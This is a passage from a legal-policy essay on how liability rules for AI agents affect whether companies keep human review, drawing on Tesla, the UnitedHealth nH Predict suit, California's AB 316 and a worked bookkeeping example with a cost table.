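Tesla's marketing shows that a company can profit from exaggerating autonomy, but it isn't evidence that Tesla exaggerated to avoid liability. If anything, the exaggeration hurt Tesla legally. It led to the finding in California, and the jurors in *Benavides* heard Elon Musk's predictions about self-driving cars. In court, Tesla stressed the driver's duty to supervise. Based on the invoice example, we would expect this from a maker that would otherwise have to pay, though Tesla's description was accurate because its cars did need supervision.

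### Automated decisions described as human ones

A health insurance dispute is closer to a case of an autonomous system being passed off as a supervised one. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a 2023 lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth by families of deceased patients. The families allege that an algorithm called nH Predict denied care that doctors had approved. They say the company knew that 90% of the tool's results were wrong but kept using it, expecting fewer than 1% of patients to appeal. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing. It says the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision.

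The case is still open, so it isn't yet evidence that anyone misdescribed anything. If the families are right, people only appeared to be in charge. The motive they allege is also commercial, since an insurer saves money by refusing to pay for care. UnitedHealth's account may help it in court, but that doesn't show it organised its reviews with a lawsuit in mind.

The alleged appeal rate also affects incentives. A company that is held responsible for only one in a hundred of its mistakes has little reason to prevent them, even if the law makes it pay in full whenever somebody complains.

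Killoran and Park warn that companies can use "autonomous decision-making" as a defence, but UnitedHealth's defence is that its system does not make decisions autonomously. Patients expect a person to decide whether they get care, so an insurer has good reason to make its system look supervised. A bookkeeping company whose clients expect human review would have the same reason.

There seems to be no documented case of a company removing oversight to pay less in damages. This is weak evidence that companies wouldn't do it, because the law has so far rarely reduced a company's liability for making its system more autonomous. Air Canada gained nothing by denying responsibility for its chatbot, and Britain's immunity for people in self-driving cars isn't yet in force. The commercial cases do show that companies cut human review when it saves them money, and lower liability would also save them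 money.

### Comparing the remedies

Legislators could forbid companies to argue that an AI system acted on its own, as California's AB 316 does. If this argument alone reduced the bookkeeping company's share to 20%, the ban would restore full liability, and the company would keep its clerk. But the company could still seek the same reduction through defences the ban allows. The ban also doesn't address makers that falsely describe their products as supervised.

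A more thorough remedy is to make the company's share the same however autonomous its agent is. Neither the company nor the maker would then gain by changing how a court classifies the agent. The size of the share still matters. Review costs the company $2,000 a year and prevents $4,000 in losses, so the company keeps review if its share of losses is more than 50%. At 20%, it would drop review, because it would pay $2,200 a year with review and $1,000 without it.

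A constant share of 60% would therefore preserve review. If the maker paid the other 40%, it would also have a reason to fix the agent's faults. But fixed shares can be unfair. For example, 40% seems too little when the maker has promised that its own check will catch forged invoices under $10,000 and the check fails.

Courts could instead judge whether dropping review was itself negligent. Judge Learned Hand set out a well-known American test for negligence in 1947. Roughly, a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected loss it would prevent. The bookkeeping company was careless by this test, because it skipped a $2,000 review that would have prevented $4,000 in expected losses. If review reduced the chance of a loss only from 5% to 4%, it would prevent just $1,000 in expected losses, and the company could reasonably drop it. This approach fits well with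 a principle Kolt cites from the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, that people shouldn't get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent.

The example gives these results for the company:

| What the company pays when a loss occurs | Yearly cost with review | Yearly cost without review | Keeps review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | $3,000 | $5,000 | Yes |
| 20% if nobody reviews payments, otherwise everything | $3,000 | $1,000 | No |
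| The same, with a $4,000 surcharge for unreviewed use | $3,000 | $5,000 | Yes |
| Always 20% | $2,200 | $1,000 | No |
| Always 60% | $2,600 | $3,000 | Yes |
| Everything if it was careless, otherwise nothing | $2,000 | $5,000 | Yes |

Judging the company's conduct is harder in practice than the table suggests. The company may never have measured how many forgeries its clerks catch, and a court that knows about the $100,000 loss may overestimate how likely it was. A careful company also pays nothing, so the client bears the loss unless their contract provides otherwise.

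This approach also gives companies a reason to fake supervision. If the company stopped doing real review but convinced a court that it hadn't, it would avoid both the $2,000 for review and the damages. A clerk who approves 400 payments a day without reading them could produce convincing paperwork. Courts would have to ask how many bad payments the reviewers stop, which an auditor could test by planting bad invoices.

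Legislators could combine the two approaches by requiring the company to repay the client in full however autonomous its agent was, and judging the decision to drop review separately when deciding on blame or a fine. The company could recover money from the agent's maker if the maker broke a promise or sold a faulty agent. It shouldn't be able to recover money merely because the agent was running alone, since dropping review would then again reduce what the company owes.
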